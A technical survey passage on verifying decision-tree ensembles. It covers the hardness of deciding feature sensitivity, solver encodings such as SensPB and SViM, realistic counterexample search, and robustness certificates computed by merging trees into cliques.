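Under the gap definition of sensitivity, the proof needs a small change, because z always moves the score by the same amount in the ensemble above. We can instead test z at the root of each of the m original clause trees, so that a tree outputs 1 if z = 1 and its clause is true, and 0 otherwise. Changing z then moves the score by the number of true clauses, which exceeds a gap of m − 0.5 only if all m clauses are true.

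### Depth-1 trees are hard too

Ahmad and colleagues' proof needs trees of depth 3 because each clause has three variables. With two variables per clause, the satisfiability problem becomes easy, so they left open whether shallower trees make sensitivity easy too. Varshney and colleagues settled the question with a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the given integers add up to exactly a target k.

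For each integer, the reduction creates a binary feature and a tree of depth 1 that outputs the integer if the feature is 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. It also adds a binary feature z and a tree that outputs −k − 0.5 if z = 0 and −k + 0.5 if z = 1. Each input then selects a subset of the integers, and its raw score is the sum of that subset plus the output of the z tree.

With the integers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, the z tree outputs −8.5 or −7.5:

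| Integers chosen | Sum | Score for z = 0 | Score for z = 1 | Class flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −8.5 | −7.5 | no |
| 3 | 3 | −5.5 | −4.5 | no |
| 5 | 5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | no |
| 6 | 6 | −2.5 | −1.5 | no |
| 3, 5 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3, 6 | 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| 5, 6 | 11 | 2.5 | 3.5 | no |
| 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 5.5 | 6.5 | no |

The class flips only for 3 and 5, which add up to 8. In general, a flip requires the sum to lie between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5, and the only integer in that range is k. If the target were 10, which no choice of these integers adds up to, the ensemble would be insensitive to z.

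The flip in the table has low confidence, since the scores −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. But multiplying every leaf value by 10 changes these probabilities to 0.007 and 0.993 without changing any class, so limiting the question to confident reversals does not make it easier.

The gap definition does make the problem easier for trees of depth 1. No tree combines z with another feature, so a given change in z moves the score by the same amount whatever values the other features take. A verifier only has to compare the bands of z with each other.

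The depth-1 result relies on the hardness of subset sum, which is hard only when the integers are very large. For small integers, we can build a list of all reachable sums by adding one integer at a time. Starting from 0, adding the integer 3 gives 0 and 3, adding 5 gives 0, 3, 5 and 8, and adding 6 gives the eight sums in the table. With 100 integers of at most 1,000 each, there are 2^100 choices but at most 100,001 different sums, so the list stays short. This method is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the integers but not in their number of digits.

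Listing the possible partial sums works for ensembles of depth-1 trees whose leaf values have only a few decimal places. If the values have three decimal places and all partial sums stay between −10 and 10, there are at most 20,001 sums to track. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses this idea to build a sound but incomplete robustness check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies a related method to a class of ensembles trained to be easy to verify, though some robustness questions are still NP-hard for this class.

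The 3-SAT proof doesn't have this loophole, because multiplying its leaf values by m + 1 turns them into the small integers 1 and −(m + 1). So at depth 3 the difficulty comes from how the trees combine features, and rounding the leaf values doesn't remove it.

### Where the problem becomes easy

We can easily decide sensitivity for a single tree by comparing its leaves in pairs. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes each leaf's box by starting with the whole input space at the root and narrowing one side at every split. The tree is sensitive if two leaves of different classes have boxes that overlap in every non-sensitive feature. In Tree 1, the +4 leaf (x below 3, y below 2) and the −2 leaf (x of 3 or more, any y) overlap in y, so Tree 1 on its own is sensitive to x. A tree with 1,024 leaves has only 523,776 pairs to check.

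With several trees, each case is a combination of one leaf from each tree instead of a single leaf. The two-tree example has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, but only six have overlapping boxes. For instance, an input reaches the +4 leaf of Tree 1 only if x is below 3, and the −3 leaf of Tree 2 only if x is 5 or more, so no input reaches both. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a combination overlap, all of its boxes have a point in common, so a verifier can find the reachable combinations by comparing two boxes at a time.

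An ensemble of K trees with n leaves each has at most n^K combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Checking sensitivity requires comparing pairs of these combinations, so there are at most n^(2K) cases. This number is bounded by a constant if both the number of trees and their depth are fixed, and by a polynomial in the size of the model if only the number of trees is fixed.

Ahmad and colleagues remark that the problem stays NP-hard for a fixed number of trees of growing depth. This can't be right as stated, because the fixed number could be one, and they place the single-tree case in P. Chen and colleagues' O(n^K) bound for local robustness also contradicts the remark.

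In practice, this case covers only very small ensembles. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have more than 10^180 combinations of leaves. A closely related result suggests that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the number of trees from the exponent of the running time. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study whether some features of a given input settle its class whatever values the others take, which amounts to sensitivity at a single known input. They prove that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for a fixed number of trees, but that under standard assumptions the exponent must grow with that number.

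Bassan and colleagues also show that the problem stays hard even when the trees are tiny, if there are many of them. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) has similar results for forests that classify by majority vote, a case that Ahmad and colleagues' proofs do not cover. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones if explanations matter. For an ensemble of 100 trees, this advice helps only if the designer can accept far fewer trees.

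An ensemble with few features is easy to verify however many trees it has, because a verifier can list all the regions. If the 2,559 thresholds of the Higgs model were on two features instead of 28, there would be at most 1,280 × 1,281 regions, or about 1.6 million. Chen and colleagues obtain a similar bound for local robustness, and it is polynomial for any fixed number of features.

Varshney and colleagues add a case for trees of depth 1, where only the number of non-sensitive features has to be small. Each tree tests one feature, so the raw score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The method has three steps.

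1. For each sensitive feature, find its lowest and highest contribution. Adding these up gives a total range from L to H.
2. List every combination of bands of the non-sensitive features, and compute the sum s of their contributions.
3. Report the ensemble as sensitive if, for some s, the score s + L is negative and s + H is zero or more.

Three non-sensitive features with 20 thresholds each give 21^3 = 9,261 combinations, and the number of sensitive features hardly affects the running time. The method suits a security check in which an attacker controls nearly every feature. A fairness check usually has one sensitive feature and many non-sensitive ones, so the list in step 2 is too long.

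Local robustness avoids this list, since the original input is known. For T trees of depth 1, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives an exact check that takes O(T log T) steps when distance is the largest change in any one feature. Each feature can then change up to the limit regardless of the others, so a verifier can find the worst change for each feature separately. If the distance instead adds up the changes in all features, a large change in one feature reduces how much the others can change. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* shows that exact verification is then NP-complete, even at depth 1.

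### What hardness predicts about trained models

Deciding sensitivity is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every ensemble. Counting the sensitive regions is harder still. But the proofs use specially constructed ensembles, with one tree for each clause or integer, and training on real data may never produce ensembles like these. Kantchelian and colleagues note, for the problem they study, that ensembles from common training methods may be easy in practice.

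Experiments partly support this. Ahmad and colleagues tested each model one feature at a time, with a limit of one hour per feature. A model with 200 trees of depth 6 took between 4 and 125 seconds per feature. A model with 60 trees of depth 8 took 16 seconds for its easiest feature and reached the limit on its hardest. Model size cannot explain these differences between features, because each model used the same trees throughout.

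The number of features does not reliably predict difficulty either. For a handwritten-digit model with 784 features and 50 trees, the solver took only about 15 seconds per feature tested. None of these features was sensitive, so the solver had to prove each time that no pair of inputs could show sensitivity.

The strictness of the property can affect running time just as much. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the confidence parameter p on the 60-tree model, the running time was 16 to 17 seconds for p from 0.1 to 0.2, but 1,100 seconds for p = 0.4 and 923 seconds for p = 0.45. A likely reason is that very confident reversals are rarer, so the solver must search longer to find one or rule it out.

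Varshney and colleagues have since verified ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8 with a different solver, so neither the hardness proofs nor the earlier timeouts establish a maximum size for verification. A team that needs a proof for a particular model has to run the solver on each feature with a time limit, and decide beforehand what to do if it returns no answer for some features.

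## Deciding sensitivity with SAT, SMT, pseudo-Boolean and integer programming solvers

To run a solver on an ensemble, we first write the ensemble and the property as constraints in a form the solver supports. The solver then either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist. To check sensitivity, we write constraints that describe a violation, which is a pair of inputs u and v that agree on all non-sensitive features, where the ensemble confidently classifies u as positive and v as negative. Any values the solver finds describe such a pair. If it proves that none exist, the model is not sensitive anywhere in the input space.

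Researchers have used SAT, SMT, pseudo-Boolean and integer programming solvers to decide sensitivity. A single tree is easy to encode for any of them, but the raw score, a sum of hundreds of leaf values, is not, so the approaches differ mainly in how they handle that sum.

### SAT solvers and forests that vote

A SAT solver accepts only Boolean variables and clauses, which are like those of 3-SAT but can be any length. Modern solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and learn a new clause from every contradiction so that they don't repeat the guesses that led to it.

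To write a tree in this form, we give each node a variable that is true if the input reaches the node. In Tree 1 of the two-tree example, let R be the root, N the node that tests y < 2, and a the threshold bit for x < 3. The input reaches N exactly when it reaches R and a is true, which takes three clauses:

(not N or R), (not N or a), (N or not R or not a).

Leaf values are harder, because SAT has no numbers. Adding 0.137 and −0.052 would mean spelling out binary addition in clauses. Gisolfi avoids this in the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, a SAT-based verifier, by covering only forests that classify by vote. Each tree then casts one vote, and clauses can count votes. For each class, the variable S(j, m) is true if at least j of the first m trees vote for that class:

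S(j, m) ⇔ S(j, m − 1) or (tree m votes for the class and S(j − 1, m − 1)).

The first m trees give the class at least j votes if the first m − 1 trees already do, or if those trees give it at least j − 1 votes and tree m adds one. Suppose three trees vote yes, no and yes. S(2, 2) is false because only one of the first two trees votes yes. S(2, 3) is true and S(3, 3) is false, so the class has exactly two votes.

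This counter grows with the square of the number of trees. A forest of 100 trees needs 5,050 counting variables per class, and one of 1,000 trees needs about 500,000. Voting also discards the size of the leaf values. If the trees in the two-tree example voted by the sign of their output, the input x = 4, y = 1 would produce a tie, although its raw score is −1. The encoding therefore doesn't suit boosted models, or forests that average their trees' predictions.

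The tool is efficient for voting forests. Gisolfi checked local robustness at 10,500 test images of handwritten digits, a task that was intractable for VoTE. The tool can also list counterexamples by adding a clause that forbids each one it finds and rerunning the solver. This is slow when there are many counterexamples, and Naik and colleagues instead count sensitive regions with decision diagrams.

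### SMT solvers

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver accepts Boolean formulas that also contain statements from a theory such as arithmetic, so we can write a tree almost as it stands. With t₁ for the output of Tree 1 and t₂ for that of Tree 2, the formula for one input includes

- if x < 3 and y < 2, then t₁ = 4
- if x < 3 and y ≥ 2, then t₁ = 1
- if x ≥ 3, then t₁ = −2

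and three similar lines for t₂. The requirement that u is confidently positive is then t₁ + t₂ ≥ δ, where δ is the raw score that corresponds to a probability of 0.5 + p.

Urban and Miné cite a report that an SMT solver automatically settled 95% of the proof obligations for individual C functions in conventional avionics code. For tree ensembles, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues introduced VeriGB in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019). VeriGB encodes a boosted model and its robustness property as one SMT formula. They report that it can verify large models and that some model configurations tend to be more robust than others. In 2020, Sato and colleagues and Ignatiev and colleagues separately introduced other SMT-based methods. Ignatiev and colleagues treated fairness as global robustness, so their work is the closest of the three to sensitivity.

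An SMT solver splits the work between a SAT solver, which chooses which comparisons are true, and an arithmetic procedure, usually the simplex algorithm, which checks whether any values satisfy them. This division is a weakness here because the arithmetic procedure can handle any system of linear inequalities, but a tree ensemble needs it only to add up one leaf value per tree. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a general SMT encoding loses this structure, so the solver can't use it.

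### Pseudo-Boolean constraints and SensPB

A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality over variables that can only be 0 or 1, such as 3a + 2b − c ≥ 2. The clause "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1, so a pseudo-Boolean solver can handle any constraint that a SAT solver can. It also accepts weighted sums, such as a raw score.

Ahmad and colleagues built the tool SensPB on this idea. It starts from the two sets of threshold bits described earlier, which obey the ordering constraints and agree on the non-sensitive features. For each input, it adds one bit per tree node, along with three more kinds of constraint.

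1. Every input reaches the root of every tree.
2. If an input reaches a node and the node's test is true, it reaches the "yes" child. If the test is false, it reaches the "no" child.
3. The leaf values that u reaches add up to at least δ, and those that v reaches add up to at most −δ.

An optional constraint states that each input reaches exactly one leaf per tree. It is redundant, but it can speed up the search.

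The solver needs the leaf values it sums to be integers, so SensPB multiplies them by a factor α and rounds them. In the experiments, α was ten times the number of trees, which gives α = 20 for the two-tree example. The leaf values of Tree 1 then become 80, 20 and −40, and those of Tree 2 become 20, −60 and −40. For p = 0.15, δ is about 0.62, and the scaled leaf values for u must sum to at least 12. SensPB rounds in the direction that makes violations easier to find, so rounding can't make it miss a sensitive pair.

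In the experiments described earlier, with p = 0.15 and one hour per feature, SensPB used Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft, as its back end. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about equally well. For comparison Ahmad and colleagues wrote their own version of Ignatiev and colleagues' SMT approach, also with Z3. These are the average times per feature for some of the models:

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT |
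|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57.2 s |
| Cod-rna (genetics) | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | time-out |
| Random synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 16.5 s | time-out |
| IJCNN (competition data) | 60 | 8 | 331 s | time-out |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | time-out |

Since both methods ran on Z3, the difference comes from the encoding. A better-tuned SMT encoding might narrow the difference, but probably not by enough on the last four models, where SMT didn't finish within an hour. The averages for IJCNN and Higgs are too low, because SensPB also reached the time limit on at least one feature of each.

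Most of the models were sensitive. Ahmad and colleagues report sensitivity to all eight features of Cod-rna, all 23 of IJCNN and all ten they tested on Higgs. The IJCNN and Higgs figures presumably cover only the runs that finished, since some timed out. Training for robustness seems to reduce sensitivity. A breast cancer model trained that way was sensitive to two of its 11 features, compared with four for the ordinary model.

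### The comparison with Veritas

Ahmad and colleagues also compared SensPB with Veritas, a verification tool for tree ensembles by Devos, Meert and Davis. Veritas looks for the largest difference between two outputs, whereas SensPB looks for any two outputs on opposite sides of the class boundary. In the two-tree example, when y is 4 or more, moving x from band A to band B changes the score from −1 to −4. Veritas would report a difference of 3, but the model rejects both inputs.

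To compare the tools anyway, Ahmad and colleagues counted Veritas as better whenever the difference it found exceeded 2p, even if both outputs fell in the same class. This rule favours Veritas, but the comparison of running times puts it at a disadvantage, because proving that a difference is the largest possible takes more work than finding one that is large enough. A slow run therefore doesn't show that Veritas would be slow at deciding sensitivity.

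SensPB clearly outperformed Veritas on the larger models, but its advantage on the smallest ones is doubtful. The two tools took about the same time on the small breast cancer models. On Cod-rna, Veritas took 346 seconds on average to reach an optimum, while SensPB took 8 seconds. Veritas found no solution within an hour on the digits and Higgs models, and it ran out of memory after about 15 minutes on IJCNN. When Veritas was given only as much time as SensPB, it did at least as well as SensPB on 82% of the features of the more robust breast cancer model, but on none of the features of Cod-rna.

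### The two-tree example as an integer program

A mixed-integer programming solver accepts linear equations and inequalities over integer or continuous variables, and can also maximise a linear expression. Kantchelian and colleagues developed the standard encoding of tree ensembles for such solvers, originally to find the smallest change that makes an input evade a classifier. For sensitivity, we need two copies of this encoding, one for each input.

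The two-tree example needs the following variables for input u.

| Variables | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | threshold bits for x < 3, x < 5, y < 2 and y < 4 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃ | leaves of Tree 1, with the values +4, +1 and −2 |
| n₁, n₂, n₃ | leaves of Tree 2, with the values +1, −3 and −2 |

A leaf variable is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. The constraints for u are:

- ordering: a ≤ b and c ≤ d
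- one leaf per tree: k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 1 and n₁ + n₂ + n₃ = 1
- root of each tree: k₁ + k₂ = a and n₁ + n₂ = d
- lower node of each tree: k₁ ≤ c ≤ 1 − k₂ and n₁ ≤ b ≤ 1 − n₂

The constraint k₁ + k₂ = a means that the input reaches one of the two leaves on the "yes" side of Tree 1's root exactly when x is below 3. The lower nodes get inequalities because an input may not reach them. If x is 3 or more, k₁ and k₂ are both 0 and c can take either value.

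Input v has its own variables, which we write with a prime, and the same constraints. Four more constraints complete the program for p = 0.15, with x as the sensitive feature:

- same y: c = c′ and d = d′
- u is positive: 4k₁ + k₂ − 2k₃ + n₁ − 3n₂ − 2n₃ ≥ 0.62
- v is negative: 4k₁′ + k₂′ − 2k₃′ + n₁′ − 3n₂′ − 2n₃′ ≤ −0.62

One solution sets a, b, c and d to 1 for u, which selects k₁ and n₁ and gives a score of 5. For v, it sets a′ to 0 and b′, c′ and d′ to 1, which selects k₃′ and n₁′ and gives a score of −1. Any two inputs, one from each region, form a counterexample, such as (x = 2, y = 1) and (x = 4, y = 1).

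The example also shows how to prove that no pair exists. Suppose we restrict the search to y ≥ 4 by adding d = 0. Then c = 0 by the ordering constraint, so k₁ = 0, and the root of Tree 2 forces n₃ = 1. The score of u is at most 1 − 2 = −1, which contradicts the requirement of 0.62, so no pair exists in that part of the input space.

Only the threshold bits need to be declared as integers, because once they are 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too. The solver starts by allowing fractions everywhere, which makes the problem easy but produces meaningless solutions. For example, with a = 0.25 and b, c and d equal to 1, u's leaf variables are 0.25 for the +4 leaf and 0.75 for the −2 leaf, giving a score of 0.5 that no real input has. The solver then branches on a, solving the program once with a = 0 and once with a = 1. If fractional solutions keep satisfying the constraints,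 it has to branch on many bits, and the running time can grow exponentially.

### Leaves that the sensitive features cannot affect

SViM, which Varshney and colleagues introduced in 2026, speeds up this search by adding two kinds of constraint and an objective. The constraints use the fact that a sensitive feature usually appears in only some of the nodes.

A leaf is unaffected if no node on the path from the root to the leaf tests a sensitive feature. In the two-tree example with x as the sensitive feature, the only unaffected leaf is the −2 leaf of Tree 2, which depends on y alone. Suppose u reaches an unaffected leaf. Since v agrees with u on every non-sensitive feature, it takes the same branch at every node on the path and reaches the same leaf. SViM therefore adds an equation for each unaffected leaf, which in the example is

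n₃ = n₃′.

The second addition comes from subtracting the two score constraints. If u scores at least δ and v at most −δ, their scores differ by at least 2δ. The unaffected leaves contribute equally to both scores and cancel, which leaves a shorter sum over the affected leaves:

(4k₁ + k₂ − 2k₃ + n₁ − 3n₂) − (4k₁′ + k₂′ − 2k₃′ + n₁′ − 3n₂′) ≥ 1.24.

This removes only two of the 12 terms here, because x is involved in nearly every leaf. In an example by Varshney and colleagues, where the sensitive feature is low in one of two trees, the sum shrinks from 16 terms to four.

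Neither addition changes the set of solutions, because both follow from the original constraints. The original score constraints still have to stay, because the shorter inequality can hold when the class doesn't change. For example, with y below 2, moving x from band B to band C satisfies it by lowering the score from −1 to −5, but the class stays the same.

Redundant constraints help by ruling out some fractional solutions. For example, a tree's root may test one non-sensitive feature and its "yes" child another, with both threshold bits equal to 0.5. The original constraints then allow u to put its weight of 0.5 on the child's first leaf and v to put its weight on the second, so the two inputs get different outputs even though no sensitive feature influences the tree. The equations for unaffected leaves exclude this without branching.

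The objective is to maximise s(u) − s(v). A sensitivity check needs only one feasible pair, so the objective is optional, but it steers the solver towards pairs with very different scores. In the two-tree example, the maximum is 10, with scores of 5 and −5.

### How far SViM scales

Varshney and colleagues compared SViM with SensPB and with the plain encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues. They tested each feature of 28 two-class models at three confidence levels, giving 1,290 instances. Every run had one processor core and one hour.

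| Method | Time-outs | SViM's average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| SViM | 0 | |
| Plain integer encoding | 153 | about 8 times |
| SensPB | 205 | about 5 times |

The factor of 8 better measures the effect of the added constraints and the objective, because both methods in that comparison use integer programming. The factor of 5 also reflects a change of solver, from Z3 to the commercial program Gurobi. Varshney and colleagues removed the additions one at a time and found that the shorter inequality accounts for most of the gain. Once it is included, the equations for unaffected leaves make little further difference.

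Ahmad and colleagues never ran the plain integer encoding, because Veritas had already beaten it on local robustness. Varshney and colleagues incorrectly credit them with showing that it is slower than the pseudo-Boolean encoding. In the new measurements in the table, the integer encoding is slower than SensPB on average but times out less often.

The paper's abstract gives the largest size as 800 trees of depth 8, but this combines the maxima of different models. The 800-tree models, which predict credit risk, have a maximum depth of 5 or 6, while the models of depth 8 have 60 trees. The paper's total of 18 data sets also counts some data twice, once for a robustly trained model and once for an ordinary one, so the 36 ensembles were trained on at most 12 different data sets. SViM is still the strongest of these tools, since it finished every instance, including those on the 60-tree models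 on which SensPB had failed. However, nobody has shown that it can handle 800 trees of depth 8.

The paper defines its three confidence levels as distances from a probability of 0.5 but uses the values 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are impossible on that scale. The values are most likely raw scores, which would correspond to probabilities of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82 for the positive input. Even the strictest level would then be less strict than p = 0.4, the setting at which SensPB slowed down sharply.

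In tests with one to five sensitive features (those allowed to vary), SViM became faster as the number of sensitive features grew. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer non-sensitive features, whose values the solver has to search through.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the ensemble has one raw score per class. SViM takes two of the classes and looks for inputs u and v that differ only in sensitive features, with u in the first class and v in the second. The confidence parameter g is now a ratio. The winning class must be at least g times as probable as any other class, so its raw score must exceed every other class's by at least ln g, which is about 0.69 for g = 2.

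The constraint on affected leaves also applies here. At u the first class leads the second by at least ln g, and at v the second leads the first by at least ln g. When we add the two inequalities, the unaffected leaves cancel as before, so the affected leaves must contribute at least 2 ln g in total.

Varshney and colleagues tested eight models of 100 trees each. SViM finished all 538 instances and was about 15 times as fast as the plain encoding, which timed out on 256 of them. They also adapted Veritas to the task, but it timed out on every model except two. As far as they know, no earlier tool could verify sensitivity for more than two classes.

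Each run covers only two classes, so these figures understate the work needed for a complete proof. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so proving that one feature can never change the class would take 45 runs. The experiments can't have covered all pairs, since four models with 100 tested features each account for 400 of the 538 instances, or one instance per feature.

### Counterexamples far from real data

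A solver treats every combination of feature values as equally acceptable, however strange. Varshney and colleagues used a model trained on Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, and asked the solver for a pair that differs only in sex. It returned a pair describing an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has a large capital gain. A developer could reasonably object that no such person will ever apply and that the pair is little evidence of how the model behaves in use.

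SViM has two ways of searching for more realistic pairs. The first scores each input by how common its feature values are. For every band of every feature, SViM computes the share of training records that fall in the band. It multiplies these shares over all features of both u and v, and looks for the pair with the highest product. Since an integer program can maximise only sums, SViM maximises the logarithm of the product. This objective replaces the difference in scores.

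The product is a sound measure of likelihood only if the features are independent. Suppose 100 training records fall into the regions of the two-tree example as follows.

| | A: x below 3 | B: x from 3 to below 5 | C: x of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| y below 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| y from 2 to below 4 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| y of 4 or more | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Band A holds 70% of the records and the middle row holds 30%, so the method estimates that 21% of all inputs lie where they cross, although none of the 100 records does. Because of this estimate, it chooses the pair in bands A and B of the middle row, with scores of 2 and −1.

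The second way excludes boxes in the input space that contain no training records. SViM uses Z3 to find these boxes, starting with those that restrict a single feature. For each box, it adds a constraint to the program, written as a clause, that the input must lie outside the box. The experiments used at most 1,500 clauses, each with at most three literals. This method can account for dependencies between features, but only among a few at a time, and it assumes that no future input will fall in a box without training records.

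Both methods brought the counterexamples closer to the data. On the two-class models, the average distance from the nearest record fell from 0.57 to 0.31 with clauses, 0.26 with the product and 0.17 with both. The combination came closer than the ordinary search in about 86% of cases. Varshney and colleagues measured the distance to the whole region around a counterexample, which is sensible because every input in the region gets the same score.

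A small distance doesn't guarantee a plausible pair. For Adult, the combined method found a pair describing a 46-year-old self-employed craft worker who works 50 hours a week, at a distance of 0.11 instead of 0.99. Both inputs have the value "husband", but one of them is female. The distance doesn't reflect this mismatch because it ignores the sensitive feature, which here is sex. When the sensitive feature was age, both inputs described a female husband. This combination is quite likely under the product of shares because women and husbands are both common in the data.

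### What "no realistic pair found" proves

What a failed search proves depends on how the realism requirement enters the program.

| Search | What it proves if no pair exists |
|---|---|
| No restriction, or product of shares as an objective | the model is not sensitive for any input |
| Product of shares must exceed a minimum | no pair has a product above the minimum |
| Clauses that exclude empty boxes | no pair lies outside the excluded boxes |
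| Search only near training records | no pair lies within the chosen distance of the records |

An objective ranks the pairs without removing any, so the first row still gives a complete proof. The other searches give weaker results. With the 100 records above, SViM could exclude three empty boxes: x below 3 with y from 2 to below 4, x of 3 or more with y below 2, and x of 3 or more with y of 4 or more. If both inputs must lie outside these boxes, no sensitive pair remains, even though x can change the class in six of the nine regions. A new applicant with x = 2 and y = 3 would still be accepted, but would be rejected if x were 4.

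This problem is particularly serious for fairness, because a sensitivity check compares a person with a hypothetical version of that person, which may well fall in an empty box. If a data set contains no female surgeons, a check that excludes that combination cannot detect whether the model would treat a surgeon differently for being a woman.

Gisolfi had earlier used the approach in the last row of the table, placing a box around each training record and searching only inside the boxes. The resulting guarantee is easier to state than SViM's, because a user can check whether a new input lies within the chosen distance of a record. With SViM's clauses, the user would have to compare the input with up to 1,500 excluded boxes.

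A team that wants a guarantee for all future inputs should therefore run the unrestricted search first. If it finds no sensitive pair, the team doesn't need to check whether such pairs are realistic. If it finds one, a data-aware search can show whether the model also has sensitive pairs close to the people or cases it will be used on, which helps the team decide how urgently to fix the model.

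## Computing robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a proven lower bound on how far an input must move before its class can change. If a loan applicant's record has a certificate of 0.1, no combination of changes smaller than 0.1 per feature can alter the decision. The certificate holds only for that record, so a verifier has to compute a new one for every input of interest, whereas a sensitivity check gives one answer for the whole input space.

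Checking one neighbourhood involves far fewer cases than checking the whole input space, but the problem is still NP-complete in general, so many methods compute only a lower bound on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. The main methods date from 2019 to 2024.

### The exact radius

The exact radius of an input u₀ is the distance at which another class first appears:

r* = inf { dist(u₀, v) : c(v) ≠ c(u₀) }.

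As before, distance is the largest change in any one feature (the maximum norm). A certificate is any number that a verifier has proved to be no larger than r*.

In the two-tree example, the input x = 4.5, y = 1 has a score of −1. The only positive regions have x below 3 and y below 4. Since y is already below 4, only x has to move, and the radius is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

Lowering x by exactly 1.5 gives x = 3. Tree 1 tests whether x is below 3, so the input still reaches the −2 leaf and its score stays negative. Every change of up to and including 1.5 is therefore safe, while a change of 1.501 gives a score of 5. The input x = 1, y = 1 has a score of 5 and a radius of 2. Raising x by exactly 2 gives x = 3, where the score is −1, so only changes strictly below 2 are safe. If Tree 1 tested "x is at most 3" instead, a change equal to the radius would be unsafe for the first input and safe for the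 second.

Publications differ on whether the neighbourhood includes its edge. Chen and colleagues include it and write every split as "at most", whereas Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness for changes strictly below the margin. The choice matters for whole numbers such as ages or pixel values, which can land exactly on a threshold, but hardly matters for continuous measurements.

An attack algorithm searches for a nearby input with a different class. The distance to any such input is an upper bound on the radius r*. For a boosted model on the Higgs data, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues report an average certificate of 0.0022, an exact radius of 0.0028 and an attack distance of 0.015. From the certificate and attack distance alone, a developer would know the average radius only to within a factor of nearly seven.

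Most verifiers check whether the class can change within a fixed distance r of an input, and a binary search over r then finds a certified radius. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the search moves to a larger r. Otherwise, including when the verifier returns "unknown", it moves to a smaller one. The largest r with a proof is therefore always a valid certificate.

### Adding up each tree's worst leaf

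The simplest proof adds up extreme leaf values, like the quick verifier described earlier, but only within the neighbourhood. For an input with a negative score, we discard every leaf whose box does not overlap the neighbourhood, take the highest remaining leaf value in each tree and add them up. If the total is below 0, no input in the neighbourhood can have a positive score.

For x = 4.5, y = 1 and r = 1.5, x runs from 3 to 6 and y from −0.5 to 2.5. Tree 1 can only output −2, and Tree 2 can output +1 or −3. The total is at most −1, so the method certifies a radius of 1.5, which is exact.

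This bound is always sound, but it is loose when the trees cannot all reach their worst leaves on the same input. Suppose we add to the example a third tree that outputs −1 if x is below 5 and +2 otherwise. Over the whole input space, the trees' maxima are 4, 1 and 2, so the method bounds the score by 7. But Tree 1 outputs +4 only if x is below 3, and Tree 3 outputs +2 only if x is 5 or more. The true maximum is 4, reached when x is below 3 and y is below 2.

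The looseness also shrinks certificates. With three trees, the input x = 4.5, y = 1 has a score of −2 and its exact radius is still 1.5. But once the neighbourhood includes x = 5, the method combines Tree 2's +1 with Tree 3's +2 and gets a bound of −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. It can therefore certify only distances below 0.5, a third of the true radius.

### Merging trees into cliques

Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by checking which leaves can occur together. They treat each leaf as a node in a graph and link two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to each other. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common point. The cliques with one leaf from every tree are therefore exactly the combinations of leaves that some input reaches.

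Listing all these cliques would take exponential time, so the method works on small groups of trees:

1. Discard the leaves whose boxes miss the neighbourhood.
2. Divide the trees into groups of T trees, where T is usually between 2 and 4.
3. In each group, list the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Replace each combination with one new leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum.
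4. Add up the highest value in each group.
5. If the bound is still too loose, treat the groups as trees and repeat from step 2.

Merging Trees 1 and 3 in the example gives the following combinations:

| Leaf of Tree 1 | Leaf of Tree 3 | Overlap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | x below 3, y below 2 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | x below 3, y of 2 or more | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | x from 3 to below 5 | −3 |
| −2 | +2 | x of 5 or more | 0 |
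| +4 or +1 | +2 | none | |

The highest sum is 3. Adding Tree 2's maximum of 1 gives 4, the true maximum.

The gain depends on which trees we merge. If we merge Trees 1 and 2 instead, their best combination is 5 and Tree 3 adds 2, so the bound stays at 7. For the certificate at x = 4.5, y = 1, merging Trees 1 and 3 doesn't help either, because Tree 1 has only one leaf within reach. Merging Trees 2 and 3 does help, because their sum is 0 for x below 5 and −1 for x of 5 or more. The total is then at most −2, and the certificate rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The published algorithm groups trees by their position in the list, so whether it merges useful trees depends partly on chance.

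Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement that needs less computation. It checks overlaps only between neighbouring trees in the list and finds the best path through them. In the example this gives 4 without any merging. But it can accept impossible combinations, such as Tree 1's +1 leaf (x below 3), Tree 2's −2 leaf (any x) and Tree 3's +2 leaf (x of 5 or more). The first and last leaves do not overlap, but the method misses this because it compares each of them only with Tree 2's leaf, which overlaps both.

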